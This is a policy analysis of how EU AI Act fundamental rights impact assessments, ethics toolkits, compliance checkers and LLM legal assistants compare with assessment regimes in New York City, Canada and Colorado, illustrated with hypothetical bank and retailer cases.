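The history of the FRIA doesn't clearly separate rights assessment from ethics evaluation either. ECNL traces it partly to the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which aren't legally binding but say that companies should identify, assess and reduce the harm they may cause to people's rights. For years, companies often assessed their effects on human rights voluntarily, just as others filled in ethics checklists. Legislators made rights assessments firmer by requiring them, and they could also require answers to some ethical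 questions. A rule that deployers must record which alternatives they considered would be no vaguer than several of the Act's existing duties.

#### Using both

Mantelero's 2026 guidance for EU-funded research adds a FRIA to the EU's traditional ethics review, because that review doesn't focus specifically on fundamental rights. A project then has to pass both the ethics review, which covers the community's values, and the FRIA, which covers individuals' rights.

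One of his examples is a companion robot that may suggest values to the schoolchildren who talk to it. Some parents could object to those values even if the robot did nothing unlawful. It is also possible that all the parents would like the robot even though it limited their children's freedom of thought.

Combining the two tests is convincing for research funding, partly because outsiders review the ethics of applications for EU money. According to Rijo, the reviewers' checklist includes requesting a FRIA if a proposal lacks one. The retailer faces no such outside review, so if it combines the tests, its own staff will write the questions for both and judge the answers.

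### The retailer, which owes no FRIA

The retailer can still do a FRIA voluntarily. Mantelero designed his 2024 model to work beyond the cases that Article 27 covers, and any organisation may use the guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute. The retailer would probably learn something from the exercise. For example, when the personnel manager reached the freedom to choose an occupation in the Charter, she might check how many qualified applicants the tool ranks so low that no recruiter reads their applications.

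FRA argues that assessing fundamental rights leads to better-performing technology, which would give the retailer a commercial reason to do it. FRA can't establish this from its interviews, but a tool that hides good applicants clearly performs poorly.

Much of the rights side's case holds for the retailer even without a FRIA. Employment discrimination law applies, and a rejected applicant can demand an explanation and complain to the authority. But nearly all of these protections help only after the harm, and only someone who suspects a problem will use them. Testing in advance takes a lot of work. McCormack and Bendechache describe research in which people tried to reduce age bias in job selection with Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, which took so much human effort that the researchers considered the packages impractical for real use. The retailer would struggle to find and fix age discrimination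 in hiring, even though it is about as clear a legal wrong as the retailer will meet.

An ethics evaluation is better than a rights assessment at identifying problems that the law allows. Suppose the tool marks down applicants with long commutes because such people have tended to leave sooner. The retailer checks and finds no link with sex, ethnic origin, age or disability, so a rights assessment would identify few problems. But the shops are in the city centre, where few people on a shop assistant's wage can afford to live, so the retailer would be penalising applicants for a problem that its own pay helps to create. An ethics evaluation could lead it to switch that factor off, or at least to ask the vendor whether it can.

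The same evaluation could also cover whether the retailer needs a ranking at all. At three minutes each, 300 applications take a recruiter 15 hours to read. She could draw 60 at random from those that meet the basic requirements and read them in three hours. Every qualified applicant would have the same chance of being read, and the retailer would have no ranking tool to oversee. The retailer might miss the best candidate, which matters more for a store manager than for seasonal staff. Random selection would be reasonable for some jobs, but nothing in Article 26 would prompt the retailer to consider it, because the article's duties are written for a company that will use the system.

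For the retailer, the ethical questions are more urgent than the legal ones, because they are only worth asking while it can still decide against using a tool. The personnel manager should raise them before the retailer signs with a vendor. If the retailer still wants a tool, the manager should then do a voluntary FRIA on the one it chooses.

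## Can ethics toolkits be rebuilt as compliance tools?

The retailer's personnel manager would save time if one tool covered both the ethical and the legal questions. Several teams have tried to build one, with some success for companies that develop AI but much less for companies that buy it. The teams have mostly tested whether people can use the tools, not whether the tools improve the resulting AI systems.

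### capAI, an ethics audit for the draft Act

*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to turn ethics audits into a compliance tool, developed mainly at Oxford while the AI Act was still a proposal. The proposed Act required providers to assess conformity but gave little detail on how, so *capAI* set out an audit procedure for doing so.

A provider works through 40 items that follow the stages of a system's life: nine on design, 11 on development, 11 on evaluation, seven on operation and two on retirement. Each item is assigned to one of four people. At the bank's vendor, a top manager would define the company's values, and a project manager would assess the credit-scoring system against them and estimate its environmental impact. A data scientist would test the system on protected characteristics such as sex, and a product owner would set up a complaints process.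 The vendor would then fill in a datasheet for the EU's database and could publish a short scorecard for customers.

The ethical part is easy to satisfy because the vendor picks its own values and can complete most items by showing that someone has defined, documented or assessed something. Only three of the 40 items require the model to reach a minimum level of performance, which the vendor also chooses.

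Much of the legal guidance in *capAI* is now out of date:

| capAI's account of the law | The Act as amended |
|---|---|
| Annex I lists the techniques that count as AI | Annex I lists product safety laws |
| Companies that use AI are "users" | They are "deployers", with duties under Article 26 |
| No FRIA | Article 27 requires one from some deployers |
| Every system on the Annex III list is high-risk | Some listed systems are exempt |
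| Registration is in Article 51, transparency in Article 52 | Articles 49 and 50 |
| The highest fine is €30 million or 6% of turnover | €35 million or 7% |

The Oxford team also treated AI in products such as medical devices as outside the Act's scope, but the final law classifies some of it as high-risk.

The 40 items are less outdated, because most describe good development practice and cite no article of the Act. The vendor could still use them to organise a project, but not as proof of conformity. One reason is that capAI's list of what it covers under internal control omits the quality management system, which is the first thing a provider must verify under that procedure.

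artificialintelligenceact.eu described capAI as "being validated with firms", but its page on SSRN, a site for research papers, shows no revision since July 2022. The page also shows more than 24,000 downloads. That is a lot for a 91-page procedure, though it doesn't show how many companies completed an assessment.

### HEAT, which starts by questioning the need for AI

The High-risk EU AI Act Toolkit (HEAT) is a free web application from a UK-based academic team and an Italian AI company. Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) explain in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* that it draws on feminist ethics, disability justice and environmental justice. They want product managers to consider who holds power over whom, as well as whether a model is biased.

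HEAT has seven areas of work, called "spaces", which a team revisits throughout a system's life:

- **Business, team and principles:** who is on the team, what it values and why it wants to use AI.
- **Impact, risk and mitigation:** possible harms, including to the environment, and how to reduce them.
- **Stakeholder engagement:** how to involve the people affected, and pay them for their time.
- **User-centred design:** accessibility, transparency, consent and ways to seek redress.
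- **Data governance:** how the team collects and processes data, and whom the data leaves out.
- **Model governance:** how the team trains the model and chooses measures of fairness.
- **Evaluation and care:** monitoring, incidents and complaints after launch.

Each task comes with step-by-step guidance and an explanation of how it relates to the Act, with optional material kept separate. Most tasks include a form, and the company can download its answers as a PDF to document compliance.

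The most unusual tasks are in the first space. Before a team defines what its system is for, it has to justify building one. It must define the problem, describe what AI would contribute, compare this with existing methods (including non-technical ones), and explain how it will avoid the failures of similar systems. HEAT gives examples of "exit doors", such as a company that decided not to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product. A team building a CV-ranking tool would have to explain why the tool would be better than, for example, reading a random sample of qualified applications.

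This requirement has no force outside the toolkit. Users can complete the tasks in any order. Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues (2025) say in *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* that HEAT doesn't force anyone to adopt its ethical approach. A company could write "AI is faster" in the form, move on and still download its PDF.

HEAT is also written for providers. In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, its designers, Hollanek and colleagues, describe the FRIA as mandatory only for public bodies and private companies that provide public services. That omits credit scoring, so a bank that relied on the description would skip an assessment it has to do.

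#### Working with a company

The Italian company contacted the academics in late 2022 because it wanted a tool for complying with the AI Act. The two teams met online every week, held two two-day workshops and consulted an advisory board that grew from 12 experts to 23. The board made 177 comments in its second round of feedback.

One disagreement was about how to show progress. The original plan gave users no way to mark a task as complete, because that might suggest ethical work can be finished. The company's staff pointed out that development teams have deadlines and limited resources. The two sides settled on colours instead of tick marks.

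During the project, a global consulting firm bought the company and now plans to offer its clients customised private copies of HEAT while keeping the main version free. The private copies give the firm a commercial reason to update the toolkit when the law changes, as it did in July 2026, but the free version now depends on those copies staying profitable.

#### What user testing found

In August and September 2024, the designers held sessions with three groups: three executives of a small AI provider, 17 staff of a multinational telecommunications company, and 54 practitioners on a master's programme. The participants found HEAT easy to navigate and comparable to product management software. They suggested offering it as a plug-in for the software they already used.

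Several participants asked whether completing every task would make them fully compliant. It wouldn't, and the designers added a section explaining what users could expect. But the question suggests that some people will treat even a toolkit without tick marks as a checklist.

The sessions tested whether people could understand HEAT and fit it into their work. They didn't test whether using it would change what a team built, and Hollanek and colleagues left testing on real projects for later. Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs had evaluated an earlier dual-purpose tool in much the same way. Their *RAI Guidelines* (2023) linked responsible-AI guidelines to articles of the Act and ISO standards, and 14 practitioners rated the tool's usability moderately high.

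### What automated compliance checkers leave out

Compliance checkers cover only the law, not ethics. A company describes its AI system on a website, usually by answering a questionnaire, and receives a report on which parts of the Act apply.

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 of these tools and examined 12: eight questionnaires, two chatbots and two tools that analyse a model's documentation or test results. They ran six invented AI systems through the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. They also checked which of 18 articles each of the 12 tools covered:

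| Subject | Checkers that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 10 |
| High-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 9 |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 6 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15) | 4 or 5 for each article |
| Deployers' duties (Article 26) | 5 |
| FRIA (Article 27) | 3 |
| Registration (Article 49) | 3 |

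Across all 18 articles, the tools covered 107 of 216 possible tool-article pairs, or about half. Some of the gaps are reasonable, since a tool meant only to classify a system has no need to examine its training data. But the European Commission's own checker covered neither Article 26 nor Article 27. The bank could have used it to learn that its credit-scoring system was high-risk without finding out that it needed a FRIA.

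Tao and colleagues don't give an overall error rate, because the right answer often depends on detailed facts, but they do describe some clear mistakes. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban concerns its use by law enforcement in public places. A chatbot running on an older language model wrongly classified a high-risk system as prohibited, but classified it correctly on a newer model. In another conversation, a chatbot corrected a wrong answer after the user objected, which only helps users who already know the right answer.

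None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that established the user's role, such as provider or deployer. A questionnaire that doesn't establish this role could give a retailer a provider's duties, and the retailer could start preparing a conformity assessment that its vendor should do.

The study's six test cases do not include a company that, like the bank or the retailer, deploys a high-risk system made by someone else. In the only high-risk example, a CV-screening system, the user was the provider.

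#### How usable the reports were

The shortest reports averaged 46 words and the longest more than 1,000. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained a hedge, a word such as "may" or "if" that makes a statement uncertain or conditional. In the scientific texts that the researchers used for comparison, 13% to 23% of sentences did. Legal advice needs some hedging, but a good report would also identify the missing fact and explain how it would change the answer, which many of these reports didn't do.

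The researchers also found that, of 220 sentences with words such as "must", "should" or "need", 168 gave the user no specific instruction. Most of those 168 stated a legal duty without explaining how to fulfil it. If statements of duties count as useful guidance, only about 33 of the 220 sentences give none. So the reports work better as lists of duties than as work plans.

Tao and colleagues recommend the checkers only for initial orientation and warn that relying on them may create a false sense of compliance. They selected the tools in September 2025, so some may have improved since.

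### How well language models answer questions about the Act

A company can also ask an assistant built on a large language model. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested eight such assistants on 110 open-ended questions about the Act. Five were specialised, and three were general systems included for comparison. Two of the general systems used OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

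Experts had written up to five criteria for each answer, and another language model judged whether the answer met them. A human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled judgements. In a harder version, the question came after a long conversation. The user then suggested that the answer might contain made-up information, and only the assistant's second answer counted.

| Assistant | Fully correct answers | Fully correct in the harder test | Expected references found (standard test) |
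|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieved excerpts | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Unnamed general system with search | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% |
| Anonymous university laboratory | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% |

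Pharos Labs had the best overall score, which was based on brevity, speed and citing few unnecessary articles as well as correctness. On correctness alone, the best specialised assistants were about level with GPT-5.5, and the other three were mostly worse. A product sold for legal compliance therefore isn't necessarily more accurate than a general one.

An accuracy of 90% is good for one question, but if the bank asked 20 such questions during a project and the errors were independent, it would have only about a 12% chance of getting every answer fully correct.

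Assistants most often failed the question of whether a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III but it only structures information or removes duplicates. They failed in 45 of 48 judgements, typically because they answered "not necessarily" when the criterion required a clear no. But "not necessarily" is the better answer, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that this result may partly reflect the question writer's preference.

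The more convincing errors were mostly omissions. One question concerned a contractor that adapts a vendor's AI system, puts its own brand on it and uses it to run a region's gas supply. In 39 of 48 judgements, the answer didn't properly cover the contractor's duties as both provider and deployer. In 36 of 48 judgements, answers about using sensitive data to detect bias left out the need to comply with data protection law. Omissions like these are hard for a user to notice because everything in the answer may be true.

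The test used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the summer's amendments, so some answers that counted as correct, such as those on deadlines, would now be wrong. Assistants built on newer models probably score higher, but the bank should still check that its assistant uses the amended Act, and should read the cited articles itself before relying on an answer.

### Does a compliance tool reduce ethics to ticking boxes?

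Critics of combined tools worry that once a tool produces a compliance document, people will complete the legal part and skip the rest. The HEAT participants who asked about full compliance lend some support to this concern. A combined tool can also make a company look more careful than it is, because a PDF with headings on stakeholders and the environment looks like an ethics review even if one person filled it in in an afternoon.

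The reply is that companies seldom use ethics toolkits anyway, and a legal purpose gives them a reason to start. The most visited compliance checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. HEAT exists because a company sought help with the AI Act. Like the Catalan authority's free FRIA software, it can help busy staff with work they may have to do regardless. These examples show demand for legal help, but not that people who come for it will go on to consider the ethical questions.

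Both sides could be right. Suppose five of 100 companies would use a purely ethical toolkit, and four of them would do the work properly. If 60 would use a combined tool, it would do more good as long as at least five of them took the ethical part equally seriously. The rest might treat it as a formality, but most of them would never have used the purely ethical toolkit. The main danger is that some of the original four would stop after the legal part, once they had a document to show for it.

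These numbers are invented, but they show why a combined tool can be worthwhile even if it leads to some box-ticking. HEAT is probably a better choice for a provider than a separate ethics toolkit, because the provider has to do much of the legal work anyway and may notice an ethical problem while doing it. The case is weaker for a private retailer that buys its AI, since much of HEAT's legal content covers duties the retailer doesn't have. The retailer could still use the questions in the first space before choosing a vendor.

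#### Evidence that could settle the argument

HEAT's designers could learn a lot from usage data, such as how many projects complete the optional tasks and how many teams decide against using AI after trying to justify it. Such data is practical to collect. For *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), researchers observed 11 practitioners using a tool to classify their own AI systems under the Act, then tested it with 67 more without observers. The researchers automatically logged details such as the time spent on each question.

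Usage records show how much effort teams made, but not how good their work was. To test quality, researchers could give product teams a credit-scoring system with a known flaw, such as too much weight on a long local borrowing record, and randomly assign each team a legal tool, an ethical tool or a combined one. Assessors who didn't know which tool a team had used would then judge whether the team found the flaw and proposed a sensible remedy. If 10% of teams found the flaw with the legal tool and 30% with the combined one, the trial would need about 60 teams in each group to detect the difference reliably.

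Even that trial would favour the ethical tool, because every team assigned to it would have to use it. Researchers would also need to offer the same three tools to companies that were free to ignore them, and count how many opened each one. A tool that finds the flaw half the time but is used by two companies in 100 would help fewer applicants than one that finds it a tenth of the time and is used by 60.

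## Do mandatory assessments change what companies do?

No company has yet had to write a FRIA, so nobody can measure what the duty achieves. Other assessment duties are older. The GDPR has required DPIAs since 2018, Canada's federal departments have had to assess their automated systems since 2019, and New York City has enforced audits of hiring tools since 2023. Colorado dropped its planned impact assessments in 2026, before companies had to do any.

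The duties that took effect led to assessments, though surprisingly few in New York. There is much less evidence that these duties changed the systems organisations use.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest precedent for the retailer's ranking tool. According to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer can't use an automated employment decision tool in the city without a bias audit and certain notices to candidates. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

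An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how often it scores them above the median, and divides each rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The result, called an "impact ratio", is calculated the same way as the bank's approval ratio. The employer posts a summary on its website. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

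Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching that law, although the employer may well be breaching federal discrimination law.

#### How many employers posted an audit

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

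The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Each employer judges this for itself. If the retailer hired in New York, it could say that its recruiters give more weight to interviews than to the ranking, and skip the audit, while a competitor with the same software might have to do one.

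Someone who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The sample mostly covered employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place only about four months after enforcement began. But a longer search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), described in *Auditing the Audits*, didn't find many more audits. They spent hundreds of hours looking and had found 116 audits, in 44 reports, by November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, had audits they could find. By an industry estimate they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of it may fall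 outside the law.

#### Why the published results look so good

Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

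Both can be true if employers publish selectively. Suppose 100 employers commission an audit, and 60 of the tools fall below the threshold. If 6 of those 60 employers publish their results, and 32 of the other 40 do, the public sees 38 audits, of which 32 (84%) meet the threshold. Employers who withhold their results may be following legal advice. A low ratio on a company's website is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue the company, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fine.

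Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratio of selection rates for many tools could fall below 0.8 once they allowed for applicants whose sex or race was unknown. For example, a tool might select 500 of 1,000 men and 425 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.85, along with 100 of 400 applicants who didn't state their sex. If those 400 were all women, the tool selected 525 of 1,400 women, or 37.5%, and the ratio is 0.75. That is the extreme case, but a reader of the audit couldn't rule it out.

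#### What the auditors ran into

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts who worked with the law. Most auditors liked its aims but didn't think it worked well. Their main practical problem, which the bank would recognise, was that the duty fell on employers while vendors often had the data. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get it.

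The quality of the audits varied too. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and considered that independent. One auditor said it would be easy to pick rows of data that gave excellent results, but that they wouldn't do so. Interviewees who knew how officials had drafted the rules blamed lobbying by AI vendors and large employers for the narrow definition of a covered tool.

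#### What the city did about it

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's first two years of enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but three quarters of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached it. The department also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

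A single violation that lasts all year could cost an employer up to $547,500 in fines. If an audit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), an employer that cared only about money would still do better to skip it whenever the chance of that fine was below about 3.7%. With so few complaints getting through, many employers could reasonably have thought the chance was that low.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a research and analytics division, and a commissioner with an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. The studies above therefore describe a weakly enforced law, and results may improve over the next few years.

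### What DPIAs cover in practice

The DPIA resembles the FRIA more closely. In both, a company assesses its own plans before it starts, and a private company doesn't have to publish the result. A DPIA must also consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which include freedom from discrimination as well as privacy. Under the GDPR, regulators can fine companies that neglect the duty up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

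Mantelero writes in his guidance that, in practice, DPIAs give limited attention to rights other than data protection. FRA's 2025 interviews support him, as the providers and deployers interviewed looked at data protection but not systematically at other rights. Most of their systems made or supported decisions about individuals, so many of the deployers presumably had to do a DPIA.

Neither source counts how many DPIAs consider discrimination or how many led a company to change a system. Such a count would be hard because companies rarely publish their DPIAs.

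This evidence suggests that the six elements of Article 27 may not broaden a company's view by themselves, since the GDPR's broad wording didn't. But the GDPR did get companies to consider data protection, which few recruitment teams would have put first of their own accord. A plausible explanation is that companies learned to look at whatever their regulator was likely to ask about, and data protection authorities ask about data.

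The bank's FRIA will normally go to a financial supervisor, which knows a lot about bad loans but may know much less about indirect discrimination. If the supervisor mostly asks whether the score predicts default, banks will probably write FRIAs that focus on that. The supervisor could avoid this by asking an equality body to help it read the first FRIAs.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

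Canada's duty applies only to the federal government. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts an automated decision system into production. It must publish the final results and update them on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change.

The assessment is a questionnaire. World Privacy Forum (2024) explains that answers about the system's design, the type of decision, its impact and its data produce a numerical score for the level of risk. The score determines which further requirements the department must meet. A bad result therefore has an automatic consequence, which it doesn't under Article 27. But a department near the boundary between two risk levels also has a reason to understate the risk in one or two answers.

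Compliance began slowly. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early Research Money article that draws on the Globe and Mail, reports that departments had submitted only one assessment so far, from the Treasury Board, which runs the scheme. The defence department had not done a required assessment.

The government has since revised the questions and the scoring several times. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists scope, peer review and the timing of publication among the problems to fix. The Secretariat's later guide to peer review (2025) sets out a process and roles that should make reviews more consistent and robust. Even with a central team to run the scheme, a government assessing itself needed years to work out who should check the answers and when.

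The clearest benefit has gone to people outside the government. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand how the immigration agency uses algorithms in decisions about his clients. Some of those decisions affect whether a person may work or must live apart from a spouse or child. One example doesn't show how often people use the assessments this way, but the lawyer could not have done so if they had not been published.

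The Canadian results are a better guide to a city council's FRIA than to the bank's. A council has no shareholders and usually no competitors, and it is used to disclosing documents. The results provide little evidence of whether a private lender would be equally open.

### Why Colorado dropped its impact assessments

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have covered private companies much more broadly than Article 27 does. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems every year. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 law will never apply (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

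Colorado's new law starts on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a shift from risk management and impact assessments to duties to individuals. A company must tell people when it uses automated technology in an important decision about them and explain an unfavourable outcome. People can ask the company to correct wrong data and, for some decisions, to have a human reconsider. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and a company may first get 60 days to fix a violation. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

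Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI law largely for economic and political reasons. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that critics expected significant costs and that many people in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid the state. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), Governor Polis had signed the 2024 law despite "reservations", and legislators had tried and failed to amend it in 2025. His office said the new bill would help "keep Colorado a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship", in a statement quoted in MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). There was also federal pressure. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that the rewrite left out a provision on diversity, equity and inclusion that the US Justice Department had challenged.

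None of these reasons is evidence that impact assessments don't work. No company ever did one under the Colorado law, so there were no results to judge.

The replacement would miss the bank's main problem. Suppose the bank operated in Colorado and refused 500 people in group B each year because of their short borrowing records. Each of them could receive an accurate explanation, and some would get their loan after a human reviewed the decision. But applicants see only their own cases, and nobody would have to examine the 500 refusals together and notice that they fall mostly on one group.

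In the EU, the bank must inform applicants, explain decisions and carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The private retailer is closer to the Colorado position, because it must inform applicants and explain decisions but does not have to carry out a FRIA.

### Which features seem to matter

| Feature | New York City audit | DPIA | Canadian assessment | FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
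| Clear scope | No; depends on the weight the employer gives the tool | Partly; the company judges whether the risk is high | Fairly clear, though still under revision | Clear for credit scoring, less so for exempt and older systems |
| Publication | Summary on the employer's website | No | Final results | Summary, for public bodies only |
| Outside review | Independent auditor | No | Peer review of some systems | No |
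| Inspection | Weak until at least mid-2025 | Data protection authority | Central government team | Authority receives the results |
| Penalties | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover | Internal government measures | Left to national law |
| Automatic consequence of a bad result | No | Company must consult the authority if it can't reduce a high risk | Stricter requirements | No |

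Comparing three working schemes can't isolate the effect of any one feature, because the schemes also differ in country, sector and age. But New York is informative because its law formally required publication and outside review and set fines, yet still produced few audits. Its weak points were scope and inspection. If an employer can decide that the law doesn't cover it, and nobody is likely to check, the other features have little effect.

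The AI Act is better on scope. Wright and colleagues recommend basing a law's scope on a tool's purpose rather than on how much weight an employer says it gives the output, and the Act broadly does this. The retailer can't take its ranking tool out of scope by saying that recruiters can override it, and the bank can't avoid its FRIA by saying that loan officers make the final decision.

The FRIA could still have its own version of null compliance. If a supervisor receives nothing from a bank in 2028, the bank may have ignored the duty, or it may use a scoring system old enough to be exempt. An outsider couldn't tell which. Unlike New York's department, though, the supervisor knows which banks it oversees and can write to each one to ask what it uses to score applicants.

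Publishing assessments has mixed effects. It helped the Canadian lawyer, but in New York it probably discouraged employers with bad results from complying at all. A bank may be more candid in a FRIA that only the authority will read, but it may also take less care, because no journalist or competitor will compare the FRIA with another bank's. New York required publication but set no minimum standard and did not protect employers who disclosed a problem, which is close to the worst arrangement for getting honest results. A law could instead protect a company for a limited time while it fixes a problem it has disclosed, though people harmed in the meantime would have good reason to object.

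Outside review is less useful if the reviewer depends on the company for data and fees. Groves and colleagues cite research in which independent audits tended to be better than internal ones, but their interviewees couldn't agree on what independence meant. For the FRIA, regular inspection would probably be a better use of money than compulsory private auditors. Inspection can be as simple as it was for the comptroller's team, which reviewed 32 documents that the department had already checked.

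The FRIA is a first step towards inspection, because the bank must send its results to the authority even if nobody has complained. But Article 27 doesn't require the authority to read them. If banks come to believe that nobody does, the duty will have much the same weakness as New York's, while making less information public.

### Do duties produce more than paperwork?

Evidence from New York readily supports the view that mandatory assessments don't change what companies do. An employer could hire an auditor, post a table that hardly anyone would find, and change nothing. In searches that turned up no audit report, the students clicked through an average of 19 pages. None of the reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Because so many employers are missing from the record, Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has made hiring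 fairer.

Paperwork also costs money that could have paid for a remedy. If the bank spends its whole budget on FRIA consultants and can't fund 1,300 hours of manual review, group B gains nothing.

Some organisations did change how they work. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audits left clients with a single document describing their AI system. Another said this helped ordinary staff see that they could have a say in how the company used AI. The auditors sell audits and related advice, so they have an interest in believing that audits help, but they were frank about the law's failings. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. However, the recruiters who replaced the software may be just as biased, and nobody has to audit them.

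Mandatory assessments also leave records that others can check later. The comptroller was able to find 17 possible problems that the department had missed only because companies had published their audits. Publication also allowed Gerchick and colleagues to compile the 116 audits they found into a public dataset. Earlier researchers studying voluntary evaluation repeatedly found that companies had nothing to show or wouldn't share what they had.

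The Act will allow a rough test of whether the duty to write a FRIA changes what employers do. A city council and a private retailer may buy the same tool for ranking job applications, but only the council will have to write a FRIA. Suppose that before the duty starts, staff at both kinds of employer read 10% of the applications the tool ranks lowest, and that two years later the councils read 25% and the retailers 15%. The retailers' 5-point rise is probably due to other things, such as better training, so the FRIA might account for the other 10 points of the councils' rise. Councils differ from retailers in many ways, and some will have been under political pressure to improve anyway, but this comparison would be better evidence than any existing scheme has produced.

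Compared with the Canadian scheme, the FRIA looks weakest in giving people grounds for complaint. One of the New York auditors thought that published audits could support lawsuits, while another doubted that a job seeker could ever meet the burden of proof. Someone who applies to a private lender in the EU may not even have a published assessment to use. Suppose the bank's FRIA records that about 100 unexplained refusals a year will remain in group B after manual review. That record could be very useful to an applicant the bank has refused, but she has no right under Article 27 to see it and may not know that it exists. An equality body can obtain it if it thinks to ask. Supervisors could make such requests more likely by publishing yearly totals, such as how many lenders reported an unexplained gap and what they did about it, without naming the lenders.
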